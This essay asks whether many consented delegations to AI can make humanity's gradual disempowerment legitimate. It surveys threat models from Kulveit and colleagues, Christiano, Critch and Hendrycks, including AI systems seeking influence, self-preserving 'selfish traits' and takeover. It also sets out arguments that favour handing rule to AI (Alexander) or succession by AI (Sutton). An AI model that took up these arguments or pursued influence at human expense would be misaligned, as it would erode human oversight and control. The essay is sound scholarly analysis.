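# Can many individual choices to hand power to AI make collective human disempowerment legitimate?

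## How separate choices to rely on AI could cost humanity its control

Gradual disempowerment is the possible loss of human control over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in many small steps, without any sudden seizure of power. Each step can be ordinary. For example, a café owner who is tired of comparing coffee prices lets an AI system place the weekly order. The orders are good, so the next year the owner lets the system choose the suppliers, and after that the opening hours and the staff rota. Nobody forced or deceived the owner, and the café makes more money. Its suppliers then install their own software to answer the automated orders.

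Delegation is letting an AI system do a task or make a decision that a person used to, as the café owner does. A handover is a deliberate decision to give AI lasting authority over society, such as a parliament voting to let an AI system write the law from then on. Disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to command resources or influence outcomes. It is relative if people stay well off but lose influence, and absolute if they can no longer secure basic needs. Disempowerment can be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could end or cripple civilisation, calls it "permanent" only when people have lost their influence and will never again have a realistic means of restoring it. Relying on a machine is not in itself disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, treats deference to them as harmful only if it has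 harmful results, for instance a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that are not the person's own.

Two moral terms are also needed. Consent is a voluntary and informed act by which a person permits something that would otherwise wrong them. Legitimacy is the rightfulness of an exercise of power or of a social outcome, as distinct from its popularity or efficiency. With these in hand, one can put the case for accepting the result of many delegations in three lines:

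1. People consent to each delegation.
2. Whatever arises only from steps to which people consented is legitimate.
3. So the disempowerment that results from those delegations is legitimate.

The argument is appealing because anyone who rejects it seems to have to say which café owner should have been stopped. But it concerns a loss of control that has not happened. How that loss would come about matters a good deal, because it may involve steps that nobody agreed to.

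### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which makes six claims. They begin by arguing that markets, governments and cultures are fairly well aligned today, but that nothing guarantees this. A system's alignment is how well it does what people want, whether the system is a piece of software or a whole economy. They take no position on whether these systems are ethical or just, so their paper offers a forecast and an explanation but leaves the question of legitimacy open.

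The paper next describes two ways people keep the systems aligned. They steer explicitly, by voting, buying, boycotting and striking. They also steer without trying to, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. The paper considers this implicit support the more important of the two, and hard to notice because "we have never seen its absence". For example, a shopper can buy coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas work for pay, and the shopper has money mainly because someone pays for the shopper's work too. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of the output of the United States, and by the paper's figures payment for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century.

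Those percentages show that the economy depends on people, but not that this dependence is why the economy serves them. To support the second claim, the authors rely on history, mainly the history of the state. Governments needed taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so they had reason to educate them and, in time, to extend political rights. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security services, and those people can refuse orders. Culture has had a cruder safeguard, because ideas and customs spread through people, and a custom that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them.

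The third claim is that replacing people weakens both supports together. Workers who are not needed cannot strike effectively, and they have less to spend. A government that depends on taxes from AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens skilled or represented, much like governments that depend on oil revenue now. If machines do the policing, there are no officers who could refuse orders. The fourth claim is that AI would pursue the rewards these systems already offer for harming people, such as the profit in addictive media, more effectively than people have.

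Kulveit and colleagues do have a present-day example for culture, though a slight one. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat began to produce a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies, including Llama 3.1 405B, will now produce something like the persona after a few lines of prompting. The persona is a piece of culture that persists because machines reproduce it easily. Kulveit and colleagues grant that it did little harm, and the example doesn't show how far such a process could go.

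The main reason offered for why people would keep replacing humans with AI is competitive pressure. A firm that insists on close human oversight is slower and more expensive than one that doesn't, and a state that insists on it fears falling behind its rivals. AI also has cost advantages. An expert takes years to train, while a copy of an AI system takes only computing power, and employers of people must pay minimum wages and social contributions that have few equivalents for machines. A subtler mechanism is anticipatory disinvestment, in which students and firms stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over. Fewer people then have those skills, so automation becomes necessary as well as attractive. This differs from deskilling, the loss of a human ability through disuse after a machine takes over the task, because the loss begins before the machine arrives. *Who's in Charge?*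 adds an intermediate stage, in which people will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with autonomous AI. If such teams win on efficiency while their output drifts from what people working alone would value, the drift starts while humans are still doing part of the work.

The fifth claim is that one system, such as the state, may not protect people from another, such as the economy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that systems can influence each other in harmful ways as easily as in helpful ones. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to influence both law and public opinion. Even successful protection may only move the problem from one system to another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. The income supports the citizens, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on them, which gives the state economic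 leverage over its voters.

The sixth claim is that this process ends in disempowerment, which may be relative or absolute. In the relative version, output grows and people live comfortably on capital income or public payments, but a rising share of activity serves ends that no human chose. The paper compares this to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and networks flourish with modern tools while their cultures remain marginal within the states around them. In the absolute version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities, even in a rich economy. The step from relative to absolute disempowerment is the least secure part of the argument, because it requires people to lose their property and their claim on public funds as well as their wages, and the paper covers wages in much more detail. The distinction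 also matters for the argument from consent, because people who trade influence for comfort get something in return, which isn't true of people who end up unable to buy food.

### Earlier forms of the idea

Christiano (2019) described the general picture before it had a name, arguing in *What failure looks like* that control could slip away through the pursuit of measurable goals. Trial and error can show what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether Alice would help to create the society Bob wants. Machine learning makes people much better at pursuing targets such as reported crime, reported satisfaction or paper wealth, but helps less with what those targets stand for. In this scenario, people notice the gap and correct the measures for a while, until the corrections become too complex for human reasoning and people automate those as well. Christiano expected real prosperity along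 the way and honest disagreement about whether anything was wrong, so that "there may not be any discrete point" at which everyone sees the failure. The essay's second half describes AI systems that seek influence and cause a sudden breakdown. Christiano presented both halves as what happens "if we fail to solve intent alignment", that is, if AI systems do not try to do what their users intend.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) focuses on the process that connects AI systems rather than on the individual systems. A group walking to a restaurant will get there even if one member wanders off and the people at the front change places with those at the back. Critch calls such a process robust and agent-agnostic because it continues no matter who fills each role. In the main example, the "Production Web", companies adopt software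 that does the work of managers, those that hold back lose ground, and the automated companies trade more and more with one another. Workers leave with very generous retirement packages. Goods become so cheap that nobody can show a court any harm to consumers, while board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve humanity or merely appease it. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to live. Critch retells the story with engineers replaced before managers, and then with banks that automate to keep up and countries that loosen their rules to attract business. Each version ends the same way, because competitive pressure to produce acts as a control loop that removes whatever is slower. The retirement packages matter for the argument from consent because they show that nearly everyone in the story accepts a good offer.

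Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, described the competition as evolution by natural selection. This requires three conditions, drawn from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems differ in algorithms and data, developers adapt new systems from old ones, and systems that are more accurate, cheaper or better at preserving themselves are more likely to replace people and other systems. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on the same argument, defines selfish traits as those that "expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans". A system can be selfish in this sense without any ill will, for example by helping engineers build a cleverer but less intelligible successor.

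The three conditions imply that whatever helps a system to spread will become more common, but they don't specify what that is. Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) complained that Hendrycks had offered verbal arguments where biology and economics would both supply a formal model. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) objected that people plan the selection of AI, and that with intelligent planning even a ruthless market may not favour selfish traits. It conceded that there would be grave danger if AI systems came to reproduce without human supervision. The objection is a good one, but it depends on what the planners select for. Buyers who choose on price and speed are also planning, but not in a way that protects human oversight.

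### A hundred firms

Firms can each benefit from delegating decisions to AI and still all end up worse off when every firm does it. Suppose there are 100 firms, and each gains 3 by delegating its main decisions to AI. Suppose also that each delegation harms all 100 firms, including the one that delegates, by 0.05, perhaps because skilled staff become scarcer or regulators can no longer follow what is going on. Delegating then leaves a firm better off by 3 − 0.05 = 2.95, whatever the others do. So every firm delegates, and each gains 3 but loses 100 × 0.05 = 5. Each ends at −2, when it would have stayed at 0 if none had delegated.

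This is a collective-action problem, in which each party does best by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off when all make it. The cause is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a choice. Each firm that delegates gains 2.95 and takes a combined 4.95 from the other 99, so every delegation, including the first, lowers the total by 2. Firms that have delegated stay ahead of where they began until the sixtieth does so, after which every firm is below its starting point. Once all 100 have delegated, a firm that goes back alone drops from −2 to −4.95.

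Now suppose the shared cost is 0.02. Each firm still gains by delegating, so all of them do it, and each ends at 3 − 2 = +1. The firms face the same structure of choice as before, but now they have nothing to complain about. If the private gain is 3, universal delegation does harm when the shared cost is above 0.03 and does good when it is below. The complaint against gradual disempowerment therefore depends on how large the shared cost is relative to the private gain, which Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate. The example may also favor the case for free choice more than the real world does, because everyone in it who bears a cost also has a gain. Citizens whose government no longer needs their taxes are not among the hundred firms. If the cost falls on them, the firms can all gain and will have no reason to bargain.

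### Whether the danger is only misalignment or failed coordination

Many AI researchers accept most of this but doubt that it describes a separate danger. If AI systems truly served their users, the doubters say, those users would be warned of the loss in advance and agree to prevent it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, applies this argument to the paper's three domains, which are the economy, culture and the state. It argues that people will stop earning wages, but the owners of capital are human and will still have income. Competition gives them no reason to let AI own the capital, since an owner can compete by telling an AI system to make as much money as possible and never checking on it. Governments could tax any income that AI did earn at more than 50%. People with money would still decide which culture sells. A few dozen people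 control the leading governments and AI companies, and truthful, very capable advisers would warn them if competition was going to end their power. Because they are few and deal with one another repeatedly, they could maintain stable cooperation. The critic guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than either catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power in a few human hands.

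That last alternative deserves more attention than it usually gets. The critic finds the thesis much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose power while a small group of owners and officials kept it, without anyone in the group having tried to seize it. Even if the critic is right, only a few dozen people, or perhaps a few thousand, would keep power. Everyone else would still lose it through the same small steps.

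A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, was more hopeful. If AI were corrigible, meaning that it acted as an extension of its user and accepted correction, then using it would be more like "gaining prosthetic legs" than being carried about in a chair, and people would keep control through the technology. The commenter admitted that corrigibility was still at a conceptual stage. One of the paper's co-authors replied that even fully aligned personal representatives "won't necessarily be able to solve important collective action problems in our favor". The co-author was unsure, and wrote that the outcome depended on whether such problems "get easier to solve as everyone gets smarter together, or harder". Rival powers in an arms race might each have a brilliant AI diplomat and still fail to reach a deal, because the diplomats race to commit themselves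 first or because each side fears that a complicated deal will disempower it later. Similarly, some monkeys whose forest borders a human city might have devoted human lawyers who see what is happening but cannot earn as much as humans who work for themselves, while the city keeps bidding for the land.

Truthful advice can inform the hundred firms, but it cannot change their payoffs. An honest adviser tells its firm that universal delegation leaves each firm at −2, and also that delegating today is worth 2.95 whatever the others do. An agreement would raise each firm's payoff by 2, but each could gain 2.95 by breaking it, so the firms would need a way to detect breaches and a penalty larger than 2.95. AI might well provide the detection. However, the critic's own attempt at the strongest version of the thesis suggests that this could be difficult, because one country's AI cannot trust another's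 without inspecting its code and training data, and the other country will not admit an inspector it has not been able to verify.

In the same exercise, the truthful advisers might not be on sale at all. Customers may prefer AI that flatters them and their party. Companies may drop products that make them look bad. People may adopt successionism, the view that it is acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the main shaper of the future, partly because it excuses what they are already doing. The critic found this more persuasive than expected but still not a top danger, because AI has to be truthful about what people can check, and that honesty might well carry over to what they can't check. If the story is even partly right, it directly weakens the argument from consent, because consent has to be informed.

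Mowshowitz expects the bargaining to fail. In the review's words, "we voluntarily grant them more and more power", and those who grant the most beat those who hold back. Mowshowitz thinks it would be harder to stop every firm and country from using AI than to pause its development, which many people already consider unachievable. On balance, the objection succeeds against any claim that gradual disempowerment is a new kind of danger, independent of both misaligned AI and failed coordination, but it does much less to show that the danger is small. Anyone who argues that people could bargain their way out concedes that their separate choices would not be enough.

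A different criticism, from sociology, is that nobody in these scenarios fights back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues let technology drive society in one direction, with feedback that only makes matters worse, and leave out how people interpret a change, organise against it and alter its course. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian of war Alex Roland, in which people open a door by inventing a technology and then decide whether to walk through. Expectations alone can also change what happens, as when a bank fails because its customers believe it will. The expectation of advanced AI could likewise set off upheaval before the technology arrives, which would make several futures possible instead of the single path in the gradual scenarios.

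This criticism is slightly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and say that intervention is still possible. But they mostly assume that the pressures will wear resistance down, and they don't measure the strength of the pressures or the resistance. This omission matters to both sides. If people can refuse, disempowerment is less likely, and any that occurs looks more like something they chose. But if the pressure is as strong as the thesis requires, a café owner who declines to delegate will go out of business within a few years, and the argument's defenders can no longer assume its first premise, that people consent to each delegation.

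## The case that the result would be legitimate

Even if people consent to each delegation, someone who calls the outcome legitimate must still show that this consent extends to the combined result. One common argument is that people chose the outcome piece by piece, so nobody may object. Another is that if capable AI runs society well, how it gained power matters little. Supporters often shift from one argument to the other, although the two can give opposite answers, as when free choices lead to a bad outcome or a good ruler gains power by fraud.

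### Nozick and the café owners

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the classic argument from free choice in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). As the Fraser Institute's *How Liberty Upsets Patterns* (2023) retells it, Nozick asks readers to imagine a society whose wealth is distributed exactly as they think just. The basketball player Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that pays him 25 cents from every ticket to a home game. A million people gladly pay to watch him during the season, so he ends up with $250,000, more than anyone else has. Nozick asks how the new distribution could be unjust, since everyone was entitled to the money they started with, everyone who paid chose to, and people who dislike basketball have just what they had before.

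If people were entitled to their shares in D1, they were presumably entitled to spend them, so taking the money back to restore D1 cancels the entitlements that made D1 just. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* stresses that this problem arises within theories that require a fixed pattern of wealth, and doesn't depend on valuing liberty above everything else.

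The same argument can be made with decisions in place of quarters. A million café owners begin with equal influence over the coffee trade, and each lets the same AI system choose the café's suppliers. Each gets better beans for less money. The system now directs the buying of a million cafés, and growers have to satisfy it. A critic who calls this unjust must either identify which contract was unjust or tell some owner not to let the system choose. Pointing to the concentration of control isn't enough.

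An important difference, however, is that people who stay away from the basketball keep all their money, while a café owner who refuses the system still loses influence, because the growers now arrange their business around the other cafés. Bystanders also lose in the example of the hundred firms. A second difference is that Chamberlain gains money but no authority, so the fans can still vote for a tax on basketball players.

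Nozick did give bystanders some protection, through a condition he adapted from John Locke. People have a complaint if others' acquisitions leave them worse off overall, after counting any benefits that offset the loss. The baseline is low, roughly how well they would have lived if natural resources had stayed unowned. By this test, relative disempowerment wrongs nobody so long as prosperity makes up for the lost influence. Absolute disempowerment probably does wrong people, since someone who can't buy food may well be worse off than a forager on common land. Even then, Nozick would let the owners keep what they had justly acquired if they paid compensation, which people without influence would have trouble collecting.

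Some changes of control also transfer no right. The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined a rolling pin that rolls downhill from one kitchen into another, where the neighbour innocently mistakes it for one that had gone missing. Nobody has acted unjustly, but the neighbour doesn't own the pin. Cohen meant this as an objection to Nozick. The Stanford entry replies that a just transfer requires something like an informed and voluntary dealing between the parties, not just the absence of wrongdoing. That answers the objection to Nozick but creates a problem for the argument about AI, because the café owners agreed to let a machine buy coffee, but no contract mentioned the influence over the growers that they lost as a result.

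Nozick's conclusion holds only if the starting distribution, D1, is just. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the history of almost all existing property includes murder, plunder, enslavement and fraud. Nozick accepted this, and thought that a rough remedy might require tax-funded payments to groups that past injustice had probably left worse off. The same problem applies to transfers between AI companies and their customers, because they start from existing property.

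John Rawls, whom Nozick was mainly arguing against, held that justice applies to the basic rules of a society, which people know in advance. If the rules include a 70% tax on a windfall like Chamberlain's, then Chamberlain was only ever entitled to $75,000 of the $250,000, and collecting the rest breaks no promise. A society could treat AI similarly, for example by announcing that no system may direct more than a certain share of a market. Café owners would then know the terms when they delegated. Defenders of Nozick reply that the rules would need constant and unpredictable revision as the economy changed, so people could not rely on them. That is a fair worry about AI, which changes quickly, but it is a stronger objection to particular rules than to having rules at all.

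Nozick described free trades that end in a collective loss of control. In his story, which the Fraser Institute's *Redistribution and the Growth of the State* (2023) presents, people under a minimal state raise money by "selling shares in themselves". The trade goes on until everyone owns a small part of everyone else and shareholders' votes govern each person's life. Nozick meant this as an unflattering origin story for a democracy with unlimited powers. The Fraser Institute concludes from it that the growth of the state ends in violations of rights, while the Stanford entry describes the steps as unattractive but permissible. If the Stanford reading is right, Nozick and anyone who uses his work to defend disempowerment by AI must explain why a history of permissible steps does much more to justify a minimal state than to justify this democracy.

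### Does adoption show benefit?

Many defenders of markets would appeal to the judgement of buyers rather than to a theory of property. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that in a free market "both sides benefit from the exchange or it doesn't happen". On this view, wide adoption of AI is evidence that AI helps people, and an official who blocks it overrides the judgement of millions of people who know their own affairs better. Andreessen thought delay so harmful that he called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder.

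More recently, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon conceded part of this case. Roon wrote that trading with "the future of the machine world" had for decades been the best predictor of any entity's success, but added that organisations converge on hastening that future and giving more of themselves to it, whatever their original goal (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Being Against Handoverism*, 2026). If so, adoption shows what helps an organisation survive, which may not be what its members wanted when they founded it.

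The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson object in *Power and Progress* (2023) that firms and investors narrow customers' choices in advance by deciding whether to develop machines that replace workers or machines that make them more productive at new tasks. They argue that higher productivity raises wages only under certain conditions, chiefly that new tasks appear and that workers have enough power to claim a share. Their historical cases include the British cotton industry, which became one of the country's largest in the early nineteenth century. Hand-loom weavers' earnings nevertheless collapsed, and many families moved into factories with long hours and close supervision. Mill owners freely bought the machines, and customers the cheap cloth, but the weavers took no part in those purchases, and until 1824 the law forbade them to form unions.

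Acemoglu and Johnson take the same view of AI. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they and the economist David Autor argued that AI could make human skill more valuable, but that the market will probably supply too little AI of this kind unless policy encourages it. Their objection applies even if nobody was cheated, as long as a few people chose the available options and others bore much of the harm.

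A market economist can answer with an estimate that Andreessen also relied on. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus calculated that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. The economist can add that nobody in 1800 could have picked out the machines that would make the weavers' grandchildren richer, and that a government trying to steer AI would also be guessing. Both points are strong arguments about long-run wealth. But an average gain across all consumers doesn't compensate a particular weaver, and the 2.2% measures profit, which is a poor guide to control. The owner of a system that directs a million cafés could earn very little from each and still decide which growers stay in business.

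### Living on capital

Perhaps people don't need control if the law protects what they own. The economist Robin Hanson has defended this position for many years. His *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) compares the future to a foreign country where one might retire. A sensible retiree looks for low prices, pleasant company and protection from theft, and cares much less whether the locals share the retiree's values. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by computer emulations of human brains, in which most humans are retirees of this kind. They can't compete for work, but they own capital, and the economy grows extremely fast.

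If the economy doubled every year and savings kept pace, $100,000 would become $3.2 million in five years. The owner would need no job or influence, only a legal system that continued to recognise the account. Hanson accepts that people who start with no savings would depend on insurance, family or charity.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine ask why the legal system would go on recognising the account. They draw on the resource curse, the tendency of states that live on oil or minerals to neglect their people. They expect AI to reduce the need for human labour in general, as oil does in those states, which would leave governments and companies with little reason to invest in people. Kulveit and colleagues made the same comparison, but here it bears directly on Hanson's retirees, whose security depends entirely on the state choosing to enforce their claim.

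Norway is the obvious counterexample to the resource curse. It has been rich in oil since 1969, and it remains a democracy with a very large public fund and generous services. Drago and Laine attribute this to the strong institutions Norway had before it found oil. The curse is therefore a tendency that good institutions can resist, which gives people in democracies some reason for hope. But Norway isn't a full test of the argument, because most Norwegians work, their taxes pay for much of what the state does, and the oil industry needs engineers. Alaska, which has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982, is a less reassuring example. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the full amount, though they could at least vote the governor out.

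Hanson argues that machines would hesitate to rob humans because doing so would damage the property and contract law that machines would also use among themselves. This is a real deterrent, but a legal system can protect one group's property while it takes another's. American courts enforced contracts between settlers throughout the decades when the United States drove Indigenous nations off their land.

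A different reply is that the state will still need people. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi deny that even artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas, promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, the retirees keep some protection, because officials can still refuse orders. But humanity would then not be fully disempowered, so this reply does not defend full disempowerment.

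### Judging AI rule by its results

The argument from free choice makes legitimacy depend on history, and one of the Stanford entry's objections to Nozick casts doubt on that. Suppose a gang seizes a state built by years of murder and plunder, then suddenly reforms and uses its power only to protect people's rights. Most of us would judge that state mainly by how it behaves now. If that is the right test, someone who favours rule by AI can simply argue that AI would govern well, without relying on the million contracts.

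The essayist Scott Alexander did so in *Against Against Handover* (October 2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Alexander distinguishes successionists from handoverists. Successionists think AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests. Handoverists put human interests first but think that aligned AI in positions of control may serve them best, which Alexander finds plausible. Parekh lists five versions of a handover: Kemalist AI (after Kemal Atatürk, who modernised Turkey from above), President Claude (after the AI models made by the company Anthropic), Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman (after the "night-watchman state", an old name for the minimal state that Nozick defended) and God. In the last version, which goes furthest, Alexander would prompt a godlike AI to "please arrange the world as you see fit" once people are satisfied that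 it is fully aligned (quoted in Teslo, 2026, *Handing over humanity*).

The case rests on viewing government as a service that provides safety, roads, courts and relief from poverty, which human governments often provide badly. A single vote almost never decides a national election, so most citizens would give up very little personal control by handing power to AI. A system that understood and served each person's interests might give them far more of what they want than their vote does. Someone who insists on human rulers seems to be asking other people to accept worse courts and hospitals for the sake of a principle.

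These premises don't include consent. If the AI is aligned and rules well, a referendum could add some evidence that people are satisfied, but it couldn't make the rule any better, and a majority against it would be mistaken. Teslo objects that it is hard to see where the consent of most of humanity comes in, or what democracy would mean afterwards. Teslo also doubts that anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent. Alexander requires that people determine this "to our own satisfaction" but doesn't specify who "we" are, and the staff of one company might be satisfied long before anyone else.

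Nozick supplies a good argument against judging a society by its results alone. The Stanford entry gives the incomes of three people under three arrangements, which are 12, 10 and 9; 4, 22 and 13; and 20, 8 and 8. A utilitarian judging by these numbers alone would choose the second arrangement because it has the highest total, 39. But under that arrangement the first person is the slave of the second, and the third is the overseer. Alexander could answer that an aligned AI would count slavery as a terrible result. No doubt it would, but then a good result has to include how people stand towards whoever rules them, and under the fifth version people could ask the ruler for things but could not overrule it. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, seems to make a similar point, and mentions Alexander's proposal alongside a friend who prompted Claude for a couple of days and set a world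 record for a software-assisted speedrun (an attempt to finish a video game as fast as possible) in a game the friend had never speedrun before. It is hard to say what the friend achieved, although the record is genuine.

Many people who accept a handover don't think it is good, only better than the alternatives. A developer at a large AI company told Teslo that rule by AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that superintelligence could no longer be stopped and rule by AI was much better than everyone dying. Mowshowitz opposes a handover, but to him every other plan looks at least as bad or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI at all. The computer scientist Boaz Barak disagrees, and hopes that people can stay in charge by using AI to monitor and control AI. Mowshowitz replies that this would require limiting the pace of progress, which Barak does not know how to do.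 If Mowshowitz is right, the lesser-evil argument can justify a handover only after somebody has built superintelligence. It can't justify the decision to build it, and the people who make that decision are often the same ones who later say they had no choice.

### Sutton's argument for succession

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of machines by reward), drops the condition that human interests come first. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, Sutton gave four steps:

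1. Humanity has no government or organisation with a unified point of view that could settle how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession to AI, or to humans enhanced by AI, is inevitable. Sutton also welcomes this change, seeing it as a great transition in the history of the universe, from beings that copy themselves without understanding how they work to beings designed by minds. People can regard the new beings as their offspring and take pride in them, or as strangers and be horrified. Sutton recommends pride, partly because humanity's own record seems rather poor to Sutton.

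Sutton's argument doesn't require anyone's consent. He bases his prediction on what intelligent things do, and he welcomes the outcome because of the value of what would replace us. Alexander's argument would fail if people turned out to be worse off under AI, but Sutton's might still hold if the successors were impressive enough.

The third and fourth steps look stronger than they did a few years ago, though the fourth doesn't account for the fact that less clever people have often governed cleverer ones. The first step, that humanity has no common point of view, is meant to show that nobody can stop the process, and it is hard to dispute as a description of world politics today. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit argues that technological determinism in general leaves out how people's capacity to act together could change. Kulveit sees a race between people who build tools for coordination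 and people who build technology that disempowers humans, and its outcome is not settled. Even if Sutton is right about the present, a humanity with no common point of view can't have agreed to its own succession. Any pride in it would have to come from individuals, many of whom would have voted against the change.

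## Whether consent to each step is consent to the whole

A defender can reply to Kulveit that humanity needs no common point of view, because millions of separate agreements can make the outcome legitimate without one. This is the second premise of the argument from consent, that whatever arises only from steps people consented to is legitimate. But consent ordinarily requires that people know roughly what they are agreeing to and have a tolerable way to refuse. They can give up only their own claims, and they usually keep some right to change their minds. A single delegation to AI can meet these conditions even if all the delegations together do not.

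### Agreeing to the parts

Suppose a patient agrees to take a blood thinner from one doctor and a painkiller from another. Each drug is safe alone, but together they cause serious bleeding. The patient consented to each drug but not to the combination, which neither doctor mentioned.

The economist Alfred Kahn described how markets do something similar in his 1966 essay "The Tyranny of Small Decisions". Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells his main case, the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. The trains ran in all weathers but were slow and uncomfortable, so many people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The railway lost money and closed the line in May 1959, to the dismay of people who had helped to close it by travelling other ways. Each traveller had chosen how to make a single journey, but the company had to decide whether to keep the whole line. Kahn concluded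 that a hundred consumers may bring about a result they would have voted against, and that a consumer "can be victimized by the narrowness of the contexts" in which choices come up.

Kahn's test was how much people would have pledged each year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service. Suppose the line cost $80,000 a year to run, and 5,000 residents would each have pledged $20 but bought only $12 worth of tickets. The line closes because ticket sales bring in only $60,000, although the residents value it at $100,000. A café owner who lets AI order the beans is in much the same position, because the owner decides about one café and assumes people will keep running the rest of the coffee trade.

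In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that slightly increases the current to a thousand victims. Nobody can feel the difference made by a single press, but together the presses cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. So even if each of a million delegations of power to AI is harmless by itself, they may still be harmful together.

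Unlike Parfit's victims, the person in a case the philosopher Warren Quinn described in 1990 agrees to every step. The person wears a device that delivers an electric current, and receives $10,000 for each step up to a higher setting. No setting feels different from the one before, and the person can never turn the device down. After enough steps, the person would gladly return all the money to be free of the pain.

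A defender can answer that someone who understood the device could have chosen a stopping point in advance. That is true of one person, but a million café owners can stop at a chosen point only if they have some way of deciding together, and separate consent was supposed to make a joint decision unnecessary.

The defender can also point out that consent often covers risks. A patient who goes ahead with an operation after hearing that one in a hundred goes wrong has accepted that chance, and people have heard warnings about AI too. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve event that society might come to rely on systems it couldn't understand and "veer off in a sort of strange direction" without anyone acting maliciously (Washington Times, 2025). But such a general warning gives a café owner very little help in deciding which contract to refuse. Dario Amodei, the chief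 executive of Anthropic, cites the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that people can rarely foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Amodei uses it to explain why early regulation of AI could have gone wrong, but it is an equally good reason to doubt that early customers knew what they were agreeing to.

A better defence is that nobody consents to the overall outcomes that markets produce. Young people leave a mining town one at a time until the school closes. Parents speak to their children in the language that will help them find work, and a few generations later nobody speaks the old one. People may mourn the town or the language, but few would call the outcome illegitimate or forbid the parents' choice. If these outcomes don't need consent, it isn't obvious why disempowerment should.

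Disempowerment differs from the death of a language partly because it gives AI systems, or the people who own them, power over everyone else, and legitimacy concerns power. People can also usually respond when their separate choices add up to a result they dislike. Voters can subsidise a shrinking town, and schools can teach a dying language. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that replacing people with AI weakens voting and consumer choice, which are the usual means of correcting such outcomes. The difference is partly one of degree, since a shrinking town also loses influence, but its residents can still vote wherever they move.

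### Taking the offer or going under

In "Of the Original Contract" (1748), David Hume attacked the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He argued that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on small daily wages can't realistically leave. Hume compared him to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and can leave only by leaping into the sea. Staying aboard doesn't mean that the man consents to the captain's authority.

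A café owner who must adopt AI or close is better off than Hume's passenger, who must stay aboard or drown. A worker whose employer requires AI can look for another job, although other employers may well require it too. Nozick thought that a lack of good options doesn't make a choice involuntary. He imagined twenty-six women and twenty-six men who all want to marry and agree on who is most desirable. The most desirable pair marry, then the next, until the last two can marry only each other or stay single. Nozick held that if these two marry, they do so voluntarily, because the others had a right to make the choices that narrowed their options. By the same reasoning, the last café owner to adopt AI does so voluntarily.

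Nozick seems right that nobody has coerced the last couple. But they consented only to marry each other, and had no say in how everyone else paired off. Similarly, the last café owner consents to a contract with a software company, but not to a coffee trade in which no café can survive without one. The first owners to delegate have a real choice, but their decisions change very little. By the time the last owners delegate and complete the change, they have hardly any choice.

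Hume thought that hardly any government had ever had its people's consent, but he didn't conclude that governments without it were illegitimate. He thought people should obey them because society couldn't survive otherwise. A defender of AI rule can make the same argument, but only by giving up the argument from consent and judging the rule by its results, as Alexander does in defending a handover.

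### People who were never asked

Coffee growers in Ethiopia have no contract with the software that chooses suppliers for cafés in Ohio. Children and people who refuse to use AI have no such contract either. A defender of the handover will say that most acts that affect other people don't require their permission. A baker may open a better shop across the road from an old one and put it out of business without asking. On this view, consent matters only where an act would otherwise wrong someone, so the critic has to say what wrong the growers have suffered.

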